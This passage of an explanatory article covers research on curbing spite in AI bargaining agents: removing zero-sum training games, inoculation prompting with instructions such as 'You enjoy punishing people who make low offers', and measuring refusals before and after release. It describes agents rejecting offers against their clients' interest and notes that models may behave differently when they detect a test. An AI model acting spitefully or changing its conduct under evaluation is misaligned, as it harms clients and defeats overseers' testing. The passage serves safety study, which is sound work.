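Another proposal is to replace zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues would also remove games in which one player's boldness gives the other less reason to be bold, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Such games can favour spite because opponents back down. But some zero-sum training may have to stay, such as debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge.

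They also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke an agent into conflict so that training can penalise spiteful responses. It is hard to tell which responses are spiteful. An agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so a developer needs to distinguish punishment that deters from punishment for its own sake, and to show that the less spiteful agent still bargains well.

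*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* listing) tested a different remedy on other unwanted traits. The researchers added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. The model showed the trait much less than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method reduced both the broad misalignment that follows narrow training and the hidden passing of traits between models. It probably works because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training changes the model's general character less.

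For bargaining, the instruction might be "You enjoy punishing people who make low offers". Prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the trait out, a known weakness of the method that later work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk tries to correct. For example, a negotiator trained this way might turn vengeful if a client wrote that he wanted to teach the other side a lesson.

### What to measure before and after release

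Taylor proposes measuring conflict-prone properties in current AI systems. To measure refusals, a developer could find the lowest offer an agent accepts in an anonymous one-shot game, in a repeated game where refusing raises later offers, and in a repeated game where it does not. A payoff-maximising agent should hold out only where refusing raises later offers. Repeating the measurement during training would show when a tendency to refuse appears and whether later training removes it.

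The developer should run the same tests on every new version, with enough questions to detect a change that matters. If the old version refuses 5% of low offers in single games and the new one refuses 10%, the developer needs roughly 430 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those answers should come from many differently worded questions.

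Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so developers also need to measure refusals after release. Records of real negotiations would show how often an agent turned down an offer that was better than its client's next best option, how much the client lost as a result, and whether the same counterparty later offered more. Records alone cannot show what would have happened if the agent had accepted.

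To test whether refusing offers pays in the long run, the developer could accept a random share of the offers the agent wanted to refuse, with the clients' consent. It could then compare those clients' earnings over the following months with the earnings of clients whose agents refused. If refusing pays, the second group should earn more. But when many copies of one agent bargain in the same market, a refusal by one copy may improve the offers that all of them receive, including those in the comparison group. The developer would then underestimate the value of refusing, and should compare whole markets instead of individual deals.
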